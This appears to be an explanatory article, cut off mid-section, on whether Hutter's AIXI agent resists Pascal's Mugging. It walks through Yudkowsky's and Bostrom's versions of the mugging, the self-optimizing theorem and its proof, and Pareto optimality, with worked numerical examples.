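# Is AIXI robust to Pascal's Mugging? What Hutter's self-optimizing theorem does and does not show

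## What is Pascal's Mugging, and why was AIXI said to resist it?

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A stranger makes a promise or threat that is almost certainly empty, but the amount he names is so vast that an agent who maximizes expected utility gives in. Such an agent follows the standard rule for choice under uncertainty. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest sum. A large enough utility can therefore outweigh a tiny probability. The name recalls Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Pascal's Mugging needs only finite amounts. People also use the name loosely for any case with high stakes, but the Effective Altruism Forum's entry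 *Pascal’s mugging* notes that the term properly requires a very small probability as well.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. It considers every hypothesis about the world that a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It seems vulnerable to Pascal's Mugging because it never rules out a hypothesis merely for being absurd. But a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that AIXI is safe from the mugger in reasonable environments, because Hutter had proved a theorem about how well such agents do in the long run. Whether the theorem supports that claim depends on its conditions and on what "safe" means.

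### Five dollars against 3^^^^3 lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) introduced the mugger in *Pascal's Mugging*, an October post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A man demands five dollars and threatens, if he does not get them, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. He claims, in effect, that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to the machine it runs on.

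His number is written in the computer scientist Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, where each extra arrow repeats the operation with one fewer arrow. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers high. With four, 3^^^^3 is 3^^^(3^^^3), a chain of 3^^^3 threes with double arrows between them. Even 3^^^3 has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms, which number about 10^80.

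Yudkowsky argued that Solomonoff induction, the best-known formal account of simplicity, does not guarantee that an agent will find the threat so improbable that the size of the number doesn't matter. Solomonoff induction measures the complexity of a hypothesis by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The hypothesis gets a prior probability of about $2^{-K}$, so each additional bit halves the probability. But a few more bits can increase the number a program specifies by a much larger factor.

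The complexity penalty on the mugger's story is far too small to offset the number in it. Suppose the story about magic powers takes a million bits to state, not counting the number. Its prior is then about one in 10^301,030. Even the four-layer tower 3^^4, which is much smaller than the mugger's number, equals 3 to the power of 7,625,597,484,987 and has about 3.6 trillion digits. Multiplying it by the prior removes only about 300,000 of those digits. The story would have to be about 12 trillion bits long for complexity alone to cancel 3^^4, and the mugger can add another arrow to the number with only a few more bits.

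Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of a program, not the length of its output or its running time, and a short loop can compute 3^^^3. Some readers of the post objected that 3 is vastly simpler than 3^^^3, which is true in one sense but not by this measure. Another commenter argued that a real hypothesis would have to describe every victim in detail, so its length would grow with the number of victims and its probability would fall exponentially, while the harm would grow only in proportion to their number. This would settle the matter if the program had to list the victims one by one, but a short program can generate an enormous population by running through all the possibilities in order, just as one can print a billion digits of pi.

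One could instead penalize hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute. Yudkowsky considered this and called it "a hack". The penalty would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the view that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because computing a backdrop takes less time and memory than computing real galaxies.

A different reply is that the threat cancels out. Perhaps the man will kill the people only if he *does* get the money. Write $X$ for the size of the harm, $c$ for the stake (what the agent gives up by complying, here five dollars), and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ and $p_{\text{pay}}$ for the probability of the harm after each choice. An expected-utility maximizer pays when

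$$(p_{\text{refuse}} - p_{\text{pay}})\,X > c.$$

The decision therefore depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities, and the reply amounts to claiming that this difference is zero. A similar reply works against Pascal's original wager, because for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it, and infinite amounts are all alike. With finite amounts, the two probabilities would have to match almost perfectly. A person may feel that they ought to match, but that intuition plays no part in a program's calculation, and any remaining difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, outweighs every ordinary consideration.

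Perhaps the best objection in the comments is that liars have more reason to name a bigger number, because it works better on a gullible expected-utility maximizer, so the agent should trust the mugger less as his threat grows. This is reasonable, but neutralizing the threat would require the agent's trust to shrink as fast as the number grows, which Solomonoff's prior doesn't allow. As long as the program in which the man is telling the truth fits everything the agent has seen, its probability can't fall below a minimum set by the program's length. The probability that he does the opposite also has a minimum, and the prior doesn't guarantee that the two balance. Yudkowsky ended the post by saying he had no solution.

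Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the idea into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, which replaces the threat with a promise and doesn't mention Turing machines. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he has to bargain for Pascal's wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers him 2,000 times the 10 livres in the wallet. Pascal has a good answer. He trusts the man less as the promise grows, and thinks him much less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100.

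The mugger then offers utility instead of money. He claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of it, which Pascal measures in happy days of life, with no upper limit and no discounting. When asked, Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return, which gives an expected 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

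Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to assign the same probability to promises of every size. The mugger then only needs to name a large enough number, and 1,000 quadrillion is tiny compared with 3^^^^3. Bostrom also has the mugger insist that his powers are "strictly finite", so the paradox can't be dismissed as just another puzzle about infinity.

### An agent that starts from every computable world

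Yudkowsky worried about an artificial mind that used a limited version of Solomonoff induction. AIXI uses the unlimited version and adds decision-making. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) defines AIXI as follows.

The agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent performs an action, and the environment returns a perception, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment is a rule, possibly a random one, that determines the next perception from the whole history of actions and perceptions. The environment need not follow a simple or repeating pattern, and an action in the first cycle may still affect what happens in the millionth. The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward it is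 expected to earn there over the agent's lifetime of $m$ cycles.

If the agent knew its environment, the best policy would be the one with the highest value. Because it does not, Hutter replaces the true environment with a weighted average of all the candidates, a Bayes mixture written $\xi$. Each candidate environment $\nu$ receives a starting weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and this set of weights is the universal prior. The agent estimates how likely a future is by taking the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates assign to it.

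The weights change with experience. Suppose that under one hypothesis, which takes 10 bits to state, a lever always pays out, and under a second, which takes 12, it pays out at random half the time. Their starting weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one. The agent pulls the lever and gets paid. That result had a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and one half under the second, so the ratio rises to eight to one. If the next pull yields nothing, the weight of the first hypothesis drops to zero and stays there. In general, a hypothesis's new weight is its old weight times the probability it assigned to what happened, divided by the probability the whole mixture assigned to what happened.

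AIXI is the agent that maximizes expected reward under this mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in cycle $k$ in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $U$ is a universal computer, and $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$ that represents the environment. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum weights a complete history, past and future, by adding up every program that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions, with shorter programs counting for more. The bracket in the middle is the reward still to come in that history. The alternating sums and maxima then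 work backwards from the end of the agent's life, averaging over what the environment might do and choosing the best action at each step, until only the present choice remains. Programs that conflict with the past contribute nothing. Random environments need no special treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can evaluate this expression exactly. It serves as a theoretical standard for intelligent agents, and the question is whether a mugger could exploit even an agent that met it.

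Program lengths depend on the choice of machine $U$. This choice matters less for pure prediction as data come in, but it can permanently affect how well an agent that acts performs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that no general guarantee makes AIXI's success independent of the machine. On a machine with the mugger's story built in, describing his magic powers would take only a few bits. It is therefore a simplification to speak of the probability that "the" universal prior assigns to a mugger's claim.

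The mugger must also adapt his pitch to AIXI, which maximizes only the reward in its input. Instead of threatening simulated people, he has to threaten AIXI's future rewards or promise to raise them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had already suggested a general version of this, in which the mugger threatens 3^^^^3 units of disutility by the victim's own standard and gives no details.

After that translation, nothing in AIXI's rule immediately removes the problem. Some programs match everything the agent has seen so far and then output a huge reward if the agent pays, while others match the same history and then output no reward. Both kinds make identical predictions until the reward is due, so observations before then do not change their relative weight from what the prior assigned.

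### The claim in the comments

The argument that AIXI resists Pascal's Mugging came up in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. One commenter said the mugging did not trouble them because they gave no credence to a hypothesis supported only by its prior. Another replied that this policy was unnecessary because even agents based on Solomonoff induction, including AIXI, are "not subject to Pascal's Mugging in reasonable environments". The second commenter linked to a paper by Hutter and added that the "self-optimizing" property "essentially implies robustness", but qualified this last claim with "IIUC" (if I understand correctly).

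A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its value approaches that of the best policy for that environment, even though the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in. The argument is that such an agent can't keep paying a mugger who never delivers forever, because an agent that knew the environment would keep its money, and the gap between their values would never close.

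The inference is natural, and the commenter who made it acknowledged its limits. Asked about the paper, they said the issue is whether the bias in the prior dominates the agent's decisions, as it does when the agent has little or no data. They said Hutter had shown that in reasonable classes of environments the agent *eventually* overcomes this bias. How fast it does so was an "interesting question" that the paper left open. The other commenter guessed that a larger promised reward would take longer to unlearn, with each broken promise slightly reducing the weight of the mugger's story.

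The second limit concerns the rewards, which in Hutter's framework lie between 0 and some maximum, $r_{\max}$. The commenter thought this was deliberate, since without a maximum the expected reward may not exist as a finite number. Yudkowsky's mugger, however, seems to need unbounded utilities. If no cycle can bring more than $r_{\max}$, a lifetime of $m$ cycles can bring at most $m \cdot r_{\max}$. When that total is less than 3^^^^3, no environment in the mixture can deliver the 3^^^^3 units the mugger promises. So part of AIXI's protection, however much it turns out to be, comes from the way Hutter set up the rewards and doesn't depend on learning.

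In a list of what he had proved about AIXI, Hutter writes that "a variant is self-optimizing", but the commenter applied the property to AIXI itself. Nor can "reasonable environments" mean all computable ones. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* recounts that Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that, in some computable environments, AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, meaning that its value never approaches the best value still obtainable from its current situation. The commenter's claim therefore depends on which environments count as reasonable, and on whether a world with a mugger in it is one of them.

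### What "robust" could mean

People who ask whether AIXI is robust to Pascal's Mugging may have quite different things in mind.

People who want AIXI to resist the mugging may want it to refuse the very first time. In both thought experiments, a stranger turns up once, asks for money and wants an answer immediately. Yudkowsky raised the most drastic form of this problem when he asked how much the mere Earth would count against a tiny probability of 3^^^^3 lives. A result about what happens eventually doesn't settle what AIXI does when it faces a choice only once. At the first encounter, the agent has not seen this mugger break a promise, so its answer depends on its prior, what it has learned elsewhere about strangers and their promises, and how much reward the mugger can credibly offer. Hutter gives an example of how much can depend on untested belief. He writes that AIXI would likely commit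 suicide if its upbringing has led it to expect heaven, meaning maximal reward forever, and likely would not if it expects hell.

A weaker demand is that AIXI should eventually stop paying the mugger for good, however many times it pays first. This is roughly what the commenters meant when they spoke of the agent reasoning its way out of the mugging. It assumes that the mugger comes back and that AIXI can observe the mugger's promises failing. AIXI sees no such failure if the mugger promises a reward in the distant future, or threatens a punishment that AIXI always pays to avoid.

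The weakest requirement is that AIXI's average loss to the mugger per cycle should tend to zero. This comes closest to what "self-optimizing" means, since that property compares the value AIXI achieves with that of the best policy and does not count payments. An agent could meet this requirement and still never stop paying. Suppose that AIXI met a mugger in every cycle and paid him in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After 1,024 cycles it would have paid 11 times, or in about one percent of the encounters. After about a million it would have paid 21 times, or about once in 50,000. Self-optimization also does not guarantee that AIXI will refuse muggers in general, because if the mugger really does have magic powers and keeps his word, the best policy may be to pay him.

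If an agent loses only the stake each time it pays, and it permanently stops paying at some point, its average loss will usually also approach zero, because a fixed number of payments is spread over an ever longer life. But if the mugger asks for something that AIXI needs to earn any reward afterwards, a single payment lowers its reward in every later cycle, even if it never pays again.

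## What does Hutter's self-optimizing theorem prove?

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter asked when an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment can end up doing nearly as well as one that knows it. He proved the self-optimizing theorem, which is that if a single policy can do this in every environment in some class, then the Bayesian policy for that class can too.

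Hutter's theorem is about the Bayes agent for a class of environments $\mathcal{M}$ that contains the true environment $\mu$. The class may be finite or countably infinite. Each environment $\nu$ in it has a positive prior weight $w_\nu$, and the weights add up to 1. The Bayes agent maximizes expected reward under the resulting mixture $\xi$. AIXI is the Bayes agent for the class of all computable environments, but the class in the theorem can be smaller. A smaller class gives a different agent, which assigns no probability to anything outside that class.

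Later writers blur this difference. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues restate the result under the title "AIXI is Self-optimizing", but they use the name AIXI for the Bayes agent of whatever class they are considering. The title is right for some classes in that sense, but wrong for AIXI in the original sense, because no policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments.

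### The theorem for a fixed lifetime

The simpler version (Theorem 4 in the paper) concerns agents that act for a fixed number of cycles, $m$. The value of policy $p$ in environment $\nu$ is $V_\nu^p$, and the highest value of any policy there is $V_\nu^*$. The loss of $p$ in $\nu$ is the difference $V_\nu^* - V_\nu^p$.

Suppose there is a sequence of policies $\tilde p_1, \tilde p_2, \tilde p_3, \ldots$, one for each lifetime, whose loss per cycle vanishes in every environment of the class:

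$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde p_m}\right) \to 0 \quad \text{as } m \to \infty, \text{ for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Then the loss per cycle of the Bayes agent $p_m^\xi$ vanishes as well, whichever environment is the true one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{p_m^\xi}\right) \to 0 \quad \text{as } m \to \infty.$$

The theorem requires only that self-optimizing policies exist for the class; nobody has to find or run them. Their existence is also necessary, since a self-optimizing Bayes agent would itself be such a policy. Hutter finds the theorem beautiful because this necessary condition is also sufficient.

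He also points out that this result does not yet show that a single agent improves as it gets older. A Bayes agent with a lifetime of 1,000 cycles and one with a lifetime of a million are different agents, and each plans for its own lifetime from the first cycle. Only agents with long enough lifetimes are sure to have a small loss per cycle.

### The proof

The proof is short and begins with a fact about averages. For any fixed policy, its value under the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments:

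$$V_\xi^p = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V_\nu^p.$$

A policy's expected reward under the mixture is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the environments. This is because an expected reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, and the probability of any future under the mixture is the weighted sum of its probabilities in the environments. If a policy earns 500 in an environment with weight 0.9 and 1,000 in an environment with weight 0.1, it earns 550 under the mixture. The best achievable value under the mixture is usually lower than the weighted sum of the best values achievable in each environment, because a single policy is rarely the best in all of them.

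The next step, Lemma 1, compares the Bayes agent with any rival policy $\tilde p$. Let $\Delta$ be the rival's weighted average loss, $\sum_\nu w_\nu (V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde p})$. Then

$$w_\mu\left(V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{p^\xi}\right) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{p^\xi}\right) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\left(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\tilde p}\right) \;=\; \Delta.$$

The first inequality adds the losses in all the other environments, and no loss is negative. The second holds because the Bayes agent has the highest value under the mixture, so no policy has a lower weighted average loss. Dividing by $w_\mu$ gives

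$$V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{p^\xi} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{w_\mu}.$$

So the Bayes agent's loss in the true environment is at most the rival's average loss divided by the Bayes agent's prior weight on that environment.

An example with two environments shows how much depends on that weight. Suppose a man asks the agent for money in every cycle. If the agent refuses, it gets a reward of 0.5. If it pays, it gets 1 in the world where the man is honest and 0 in the world where he is a liar. The agent lives for 1,000 cycles and gives the liar's world a weight of 0.9 and the honest man's world 0.1. The best policy in the liar's world is to always refuse, for a total reward of 500, and the best policy in the honest man's world is to always pay, for a total of 1,000.

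Suppose the rival policy pays in the first cycle to see what happens, then does whatever has proved right. It loses 0.5 in the liar's world and nothing in the honest man's, so its weighted average loss is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. By Lemma 1, the Bayes agent loses at most 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 in the liar's world and at most 0.45/0.1 = 4.5 in the honest man's. The Bayes agent actually does the same as the rival, because one payment costs little and might reveal a way to gain 500. It therefore loses 0.5 in the liar's world, which equals the bound, and nothing in the honest man's, where the bound is 4.5.

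Suppose the honest man's weight is 0.0001 instead. The rival's average loss is just under 0.5, so dividing by the weight gives a bound of about 5,000. The agent can lose at most 1,000 units of reward in its lifetime, so this bound guarantees nothing, and the Bayes agent does badly here. It would lose about 0.5 by testing the man, for an expected gain of only 0.0001 × 500 = 0.05, so it never tests him. If he is honest, it misses half the reward it could have had. With a lifetime of a million cycles, the expected gain from a test rises to 50, so the agent tests him once and learns whether he is honest. The bound is still about 5,000, but that is only 0.005 per cycle.

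This makes the theorem an awkward defense against muggers. In this small class, an agent that always refuses is not self-optimizing, because it loses 0.5 per cycle for its whole life if the man is honest. A self-optimizing agent with a long enough life has to accept even a very suspicious man's offer at least once, so it loses the stake at least once if he is lying.

### Endless lists of environments

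With two environments, or any finite number, the rest of the proof is easy. The rival's loss per cycle goes to zero in each environment, so the weighted average of these losses also goes to zero, even after dividing by the fixed number $w_\mu$.

An infinite class of environments is harder to handle because the rival may need a thousand cycles to do well in one environment, a million in the next and a billion in the one after that. However long the lifetime, the rival may still do terribly in environments further down the list. Lemma 2 in Hutter's paper deals with those environments by splitting the list in two.

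Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that we want the average loss per cycle to be below 0.02. Since the weights add up to 1, some finite number of environments at the top of the list hold at least 99 percent of the weight. The rest hold at most 1 percent, and the rival can't lose more than 1 per cycle in any of them, so together they add at most 0.01 to the average. We then choose a lifetime so long that the rival loses less than 0.01 per cycle in each of the environments at the top, which keeps the total below 0.02. The same argument works for any positive target, so the average goes to zero as the lifetime grows.

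The argument works only if the same maximum reward applies to all the environments. Otherwise, an environment with a tiny weight could contribute an enormous loss, as in Pascal's Mugging.

The theorem also has a quantitative version. If the rival's total loss is at most $\Delta(m)$ in every environment of the class, the Bayes agent's total loss is at most $\Delta(m)/w_\mu$. Hutter correctly describes this as the same performance "save for a constant factor", but the constant may be huge. If the weights follow the universal prior and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, $1/w_\mu$ is about $10^{30}$. The factor doesn't grow with the lifetime, so its effect disappears in the limit. But for an agent that runs for fewer than $10^{30}$ cycles, the bound may not rule out any amount of loss, though the agent won't necessarily do that badly.

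### An agent that lives forever

To get a result about a single agent, Hutter drops the fixed lifetime and gives later rewards less weight instead. He multiplies the reward in cycle $i$ by a discount $\gamma_i$, chosen so that all the discounts together have a finite sum. The value of a policy $\pi$ from cycle $k$ onwards is then the weighted average of the rewards still to come:

$$V_{k}^{\pi\nu} = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\gamma_k r_k + \gamma_{k+1} r_{k+1} + \cdots\right], \qquad \Gamma_k = \gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \cdots$$

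The expectation is for environment $\nu$, given everything that happened before cycle $k$. If we didn't divide by $\Gamma_k$, every policy's future value would shrink to zero, and any two policies would look equally good in the end.

Theorem 7 then has the same form as before. Let $\tilde\pi_1, \tilde\pi_2, \ldots$ be policies, where $\tilde\pi_k$ takes over at cycle $k$. If the value of $\tilde\pi_k$ from cycle $k$ on approaches the best possible value in every environment of the class as $k$ grows, then, with probability 1, the value of the Bayes agent approaches the best possible value in the true environment. The policy that takes over at cycle 1,000 may have nothing in common with the one that takes over at cycle 1,001, whereas the Bayes agent follows a single policy from start to finish.

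The proof repeats Lemma 1 with the current weights, as updated by experience, in place of the starting weights. The bound is now the rival's average loss divided by the current weight of the truth. If that weight sank towards zero, the bound could grow even while the rival's loss shrank.

Hutter shows that this almost never happens. The argument uses the truth's starting weight divided by its current weight, a ratio that begins at 1 and rises when the truth's weight falls. In the previous section's example, the hypothesis that the lever always pays out has a weight of 0.8, and the hypothesis that it pays out half the time has a weight of 0.2. Suppose the second is true. If the lever pays out, the truth's weight drops to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the ratio rises to 1.8. If it doesn't, the first hypothesis is ruled out, the truth's weight rises to 1, and the ratio falls to 0.2. Each outcome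 has a probability of one half, so the ratio's average after the pull is the average of 1.8 and 0.2, which is 1, the same as its starting value.

In general, the expected next value of this ratio is never above its present value. This makes the ratio a supermartingale, and a supermartingale that can't go below zero settles at a finite value with probability 1. The truth's current weight therefore stays above some positive number. A run of misleading evidence can push it down, but the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred.

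Theorem 7 compares the agent's discounted value from the current cycle onward with the best value any policy could achieve from that point. Earlier losses therefore don't count, whereas the theorem for fixed lifetimes uses an average over the whole lifetime, which includes every loss since the first cycle. If an agent has already given away something it needed to earn any reward at all, the best achievable value and its own value are both zero. The gap between them is then zero, so the agent still counts as performing optimally.

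The past actions in the theorem may also come from any policy, either the Bayes agent's own or another that acted until cycle $k$. The conclusion holds for a given past if the rival policies do well after that same past. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents of this kind, calls the theorem "a source of great confusion" because Hutter's later textbook version is not explicit about how the histories arise. The thesis restates the theorem with a separate policy $\pi$ that produces the past. In this version, if the rivals approach the best value of every environment $\nu$ in the class on histories that $\pi$ produces in the *true* environment $\mu$, then the Bayes agent approaches the best value of $\mu$ on those histories.

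So if another policy explores enough, the Bayes agent can take over from it and act nearly optimally. This doesn't show that the Bayes agent would have explored enough by itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) identifies the belief that exploration is too dangerous as the main obstacle to proving that Bayesian players converge in general. Proving a result about the Bayes agent on its own history normally requires showing that the rival policies do well after *any* history, because the Bayes agent's own history is hard to predict.

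*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) separates the two kinds of success by including the policy that produced the past, called the "historic policy", in its definition of self-optimizing. Its agent learns to predict its own future reward directly, without a model of the environment, and occasionally takes a random action. Under the paper's assumptions, this agent comes arbitrarily close to the best value on histories it has produced itself. But the paper also constructs a class of environments and a historic policy for which some policy is self-optimizing and the agent's is not even nearly so. The agent learns how good each action was when the historic policy chose the later actions, which can be a poor guide to how good the action is when a better policy takes over.

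### Worlds where the agent can always go back

Hutter's theorem applies only to classes of environments for which a self-optimizing policy exists. His main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the current observation and the agent's action, so the current observation fully describes the state of the world. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. This is a mild condition, since other results often require the same of every policy. It still rules out any state that the agent can enter and never leave, such as a pit in a town that nobody can climb out of.

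The case of the man who asks for money in every cycle fits into this class. It is a two-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts.

The rival policy for this class acts at random for the first $k_0$ cycles and counts how often each action leads from each state to each other state. It then computes the best policy for the world that these counts suggest and follows it in all later cycles. Because the world is ergodic, every state can be reached from every other, and random actions will sometimes get there, so the counts keep growing in every part of the world.

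The policy should explore for about $m^{2/3}$ cycles, which balances two sources of loss. The random phase loses at most a share $k_0/m$ of the lifetime's reward. The error in the estimates, and with it the loss per cycle afterwards, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k_0}$. When $k_0$ is about $m^{2/3}$, both are about $m^{-1/3}$, up to a constant factor. With a lifetime of a million cycles, the policy explores for about 10,000, and each loss is around one percent, times that constant. With a lifetime a thousand times as long, it explores for about a million cycles, and each loss is only ten times smaller, around a tenth of a percent.

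The constant depends on the environment and may be large. Suppose there are ten states and two actions, and the least likely transition has probability one half. The proof then guarantees that nine random actions will reach a given state with probability at least $(1/4)^9$, or one in 262,144. Hutter did not try to find an efficient policy, since any self-optimizing one would suffice.

Theorem 4 then implies that the Bayes agent for any finite or countable class of ergodic processes is also self-optimizing. If the class is finite, the agent's loss per cycle shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/3}$, because the largest of the environments' constants works for all of them. An infinite class may have no largest constant, in which case the theorem gives no rate. Hutter left bounds for finite times to future research.

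The discounted version also has a condition on how far ahead the agent looks. Hutter defines the effective horizon at cycle $k$ as roughly the number of upcoming cycles that hold half of the remaining discount weight. With geometric discounting, the usual choice, each cycle counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.99, the effective horizon is about 69 cycles at every age. With $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, it is about $k$ cycles, so an agent in its millionth cycle looks about a million cycles ahead. The result for ergodic processes holds if $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ approaches 1, which it does for $1/k^2$ but not for geometric discounting.

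The reason is that the rival policy, whenever it takes over, ignores everything that has happened, explores from scratch and then exploits what it has found. This is wasteful, but it works after any history, including the Bayes agent's own, as Theorem 7 requires. If the horizon keeps growing, exploration takes up a shrinking share of it and the waste becomes negligible. If the horizon stays at 69 cycles, a 69-cycle exploration phase can waste up to half of everything the agent cares about, however late it starts.

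The example of the man who asks for money shows the effect on the Bayes agent itself. Suppose again that the agent gives a weight of 0.0001 to the man being honest. With a discount factor of 0.99, the current cycle makes up one percent of all the discounted reward still to come, so paying to test the man is worthwhile only if he is honest with a probability of about one percent or more. The agent therefore refuses. It learns nothing by refusing, so it faces the same calculation in every later cycle and never pays. With discounts of $1/k^2$, the current cycle's share is about $1/k$ and keeps falling. The agent puts the test off for a long time, but at around cycle 20,000 it pays once and finds out whether the man is honest.

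A patient agent with a geometric discount, say 0.99999, would have tested him at once. But for any fixed discount factor, there is a weight so low that the agent never tests. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that, for ergodic processes in general, a bad enough prior can lock a Bayes agent with a bounded horizon into its initial beliefs. Catt and colleagues warn that there may be no widely recognized class of environments that allows self-optimizing policies under geometric discounting.

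### Pareto optimality is a weaker property

The same paper proves that the Bayes agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Writers often mention this property together with self-optimization. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, lists both among the "nice properties" of the Bayesian agent. However, the two have very different requirements and differ greatly in value.

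The Bayes agent is Pareto optimal for any class of environments. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, its weighted sum of values would be higher than the Bayes agent's, which is already the highest possible. So AIXI is Pareto optimal, though it is not self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments.

But a Pareto-optimal agent may do very badly. In the example with a lifetime of 1,000 cycles and a weight of 0.0001 on the man being honest, the Bayes agent always refuses. This is Pareto optimal, because any policy that does better in the honest man's world has to pay at least once, and would lose 0.5 units of reward by making the same payment in the liar's world. The agent still forgoes 500 units of reward if the man is honest. Pareto optimality only guarantees that any policy that avoids this loss gets less reward in some other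 world, even if only slightly less.

Hutter also proves a stronger form, balanced Pareto optimality, which limits how much a rival can gain from such a bargain. If a rival does worse than the Bayes agent in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most that loss multiplied by the weight of the environment where it loses, divided by the weight of the one where it gains. Here the ratio is 9,999, so a rival that gives up 0.5 in the liar's world could gain up to about 5,000 in the honest man's. The actual gain of 500 is well within the limit. Both forms of the property take the agent's prior as given. If the prior puts far too little weight on the truth, an agent can satisfy both and still keep making the same serious mistake in the real world.

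### Self-AIXI and a borrowed proof

The proof of the theorem uses very little about the Bayes agent, and Catt and colleagues carried it over to a different agent. Their agent, Self-AIXI, replaces most of AIXI's search through possible futures with a prediction of its own behaviour. It keeps a mixture over policies as well as one over environments, and updates the policy mixture based on its own actions. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming its later actions will follow that prediction.

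Catt and colleagues show that Self-AIXI inherits the self-optimizing property under one more assumption. The behaviour the agent predicts for itself must be nearly as good as the self-optimizing policies in the theorem, as measured under the mixture over environments, and any shortfall must shrink to zero. The chain of inequalities from Lemma 1 then still holds with the shortfall added at the end. However, this assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and they say they had not yet found an interesting class in which it and the other assumptions all hold.

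Kim and Lee also report, citing earlier criticism by Cole Wyeth, that the attempt to prove Self-AIXI asymptotically optimal relies on unjustified assumptions. They repair the result by making the agent act randomly with a small fixed probability, which brings its value within a small distance of the best value on its own histories. The inheritance therefore holds mathematically, but it adds no new kind of environment in which a mugger would face a self-optimizing agent.

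### What has to be true before the theorem applies

Anyone who wants to use the theorem in an argument about muggers has to check four assumptions.

1. The true environment is in the class and has a positive weight. The proof divides by that weight, so there is no guarantee for an agent that has ruled out the world it lives in.
2. Rewards have a maximum that is the same in every environment. Lemma 2 uses it to keep the unlikely environments from dominating the average.
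3. The horizon is long and, for an agent that lives forever, keeps growing. Theorem 7 doesn't list this as a separate condition, but without it the rival policies for ergodic processes stop working.
4. Some policy, or sequence of policies, is self-optimizing for the *whole* class. Two environments are enough to break this assumption if the first action leads to permanent reward in one and permanent ruin in the other, and the reverse action does the opposite.

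The fourth assumption covers every world the agent considers possible, as well as the one it lives in. An agent can therefore live in a reasonable world, with no magic and no pits, and still fall outside the theorem because it gives a little weight to unreasonable worlds. AIXI gives some weight to every computable world, including those in which the mugger is telling the truth and refusing him has permanent consequences. The LessWrong commenter's claim that AIXI is safe "in reasonable environments" seems to put a condition only on the world the agent lives in.

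## How much can a mugger offer when rewards are bounded?

A maximum reward limits what a mugger can offer AIXI, even at their first meeting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent already earns 0.5 in every cycle, the mugger can offer at most another 0.5 per cycle. He can promise that extra reward for more cycles, but he can't lengthen the agent's life or change how it weighs future rewards, so even 3^^^^3 good cycles have limited value to it.

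### The rule for paying

Suppose the mugger asks for a stake $c$ in cycle $k$ and promises the agent an extra reward of $g$ in every later cycle. Let $p$ be the amount by which paying raises the probability of this gain.

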